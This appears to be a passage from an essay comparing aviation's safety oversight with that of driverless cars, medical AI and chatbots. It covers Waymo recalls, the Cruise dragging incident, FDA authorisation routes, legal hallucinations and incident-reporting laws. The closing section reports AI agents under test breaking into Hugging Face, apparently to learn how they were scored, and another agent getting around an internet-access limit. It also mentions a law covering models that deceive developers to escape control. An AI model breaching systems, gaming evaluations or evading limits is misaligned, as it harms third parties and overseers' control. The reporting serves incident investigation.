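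Waymo's record is still short by aviation's standard. Assuming an average of 20 mph, 271 million miles is less than 14 million hours. Even a perfect record of that length would not be enough to show that a single hazardous failure condition stays within aviation's limit. The total also combines miles from many software releases, because each release has too few miles to analyze on its own. Waymo says it judges every release separately before using it, with tests and a written safety case. The public therefore has only Waymo's word and the record of earlier releases as evidence for the version now on the road.

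### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver, saying, among other reasons, that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software, but General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

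Federal reports are not enough to compare Cruise's crash record with Waymo's, because companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their miles, and only Waymo reports its miles voluntarily. IIHS found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles from 2021 to 2024 but could not calculate a crash rate.

### Quick updates that did not hold

Under American law, a software update that corrects a safety defect in a car counts as a recall, even if the car never goes to a garage. Waymo owns its cars and can update all of them in days, but three of its recent repairs did not end the problem each was meant to fix.

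| Fault | Early cases | Repair | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | From May 2025, Atlanta | Software, November 2025 | Most violations came after the repair; new federal inquiry in November 2026 |
| Driving into floodwater | 20 April 2026 | Changed operations the same day | Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026, Phoenix | Software, 16 to 29 June 2026 | New cases in November, then California's ban |

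NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives the flood date. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* covers the school bus inquiry and includes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the freeway fault. Six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April. A company committee restricted freeway driving, changed some procedures and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo stopped freeway driving and wrote software to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them. It sent the software to all 3,871 cars within two weeks and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. In November three cars entered a closed construction zone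 on Route 101. Another tried to pass police who were slowing the traffic.

The California DMV then called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Waymo suspended freeway trips everywhere and filed another recall, but had no remedy ready on 20 November (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). None of the freeway cases caused a collision or an injury.

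Unlike the airlines with the A320, Waymo had no sound older version to go back to. It had to teach the system to handle construction zones, where cones and signs can be arranged in more ways than anyone can list in advance. Fast delivery shortens the last step of a repair, but finding a correction that worked took months, and after seven months Waymo still had none for freeways.

### Medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI by January 2025, about three-quarters of them for reading medical images. More than nine in ten went through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Like the 737 MAX's amended certificate, this route relies on the record of an earlier product.

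Few of these products had to be shown to work on patients first. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 devices that the FDA authorised from 2015 to 2020. For 126 of them, the makers had submitted only retrospective studies, which run the software on data collected earlier. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah, Fang and colleagues, 2024) looked at 521 authorisations and found randomised trials for 22 and no published clinical validation for 226. Some makers may hold unpublished evidence, so 226 is an upper limit on the number without clinical validation.

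The FDA asked for more evidence when software would work without a doctor. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which detects eye disease caused by diabetes and needs no specialist to interpret the image. The maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics, where it correctly identified about 87 per cent of those with the disease and 90 per cent of those without. Most of the other products only advise a radiologist who also looks at the scan, which probably explains much of the speed.

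A company used to have to go back to the FDA whenever a change to its medical AI model could significantly affect safety. Under a 2022 law, it can instead submit a change plan with its original application. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, the tests each new version must pass and the possible harms. Once the FDA accepts it, the company can retrain the model within the plan's limits without asking again. Aviation regulators have nothing as permissive for machine-learning systems.

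Hospitals also use software that never went through this process, such as Epic's sepsis tool, which reached hundreds of them.

### General-purpose AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without needing regulatory approval. By July 2025 about 700 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, were using it every week, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), a paper written partly by OpenAI staff. Nobody had to define an operational domain for it, so people used it for whatever they liked, including law and medicine.

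In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 after they cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested specialist legal research tools from the two main publishers and found false or unsupported statements in 17 to 33 per cent of answers.

A study of medical advice offers the closest parallel to the lessons of cockpit accidents. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of someone falling ill and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone from the same descriptions, chatbots named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases. People using the chatbots did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people using their usual methods. The chatbot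 users left out details or did not act on correct suggestions. Testing the software alone would have missed this problem, just as testing the 777's autothrottle without a crew would not have revealed the one that contributed to the Asiana 214 crash.

These results are all for models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But nobody publishes a table like Waymo's for legal or medical answers, because nobody counts the consequential uses or checks enough of the results. So adoption was far faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's account would suggest if it applied to every use. Their account fits better for work that people hand over entirely, without reading the answer first.

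### Is there a repair loop?

Among AI systems already in use, driverless cars have the safety oversight most like aviation's. NHTSA collects crash reports and can open investigations and oversee recalls. The NTSB also investigates some crashes, including one in January 2026 in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. But the data on miles driven, which are needed to calculate crash rates, are poor. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tried to turn incident counts into rates and found usable mileage data only for California, and for only four of the twelve years the paper's incident records cover. No comparable data exist for chatbots.

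Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if someone has died. An amending law in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay since August 2025.

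California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Three of its four definitions of an incident require harm to have already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The law therefore leaves out most near misses, which aviation's reporting systems collect.

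A break-in in July 2026 tested outside investigation. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified the source, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published reviews. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test was scoring them.

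The findings came out 41 days after the disclosure, not much later than the 30 days ICAO sets for a preliminary report. Outsiders also examined why the agents acted as they did, whereas a company might have described only how they got in. But the arrangement depended on OpenAI's cooperation. METR and Redwood don't have the NTSB's legal powers to secure evidence, and no American regulator can order every developer to make the same repair, the way an airworthiness directive requires repairs to aircraft. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got around a limit on its internet access, and that the company stopped the run.
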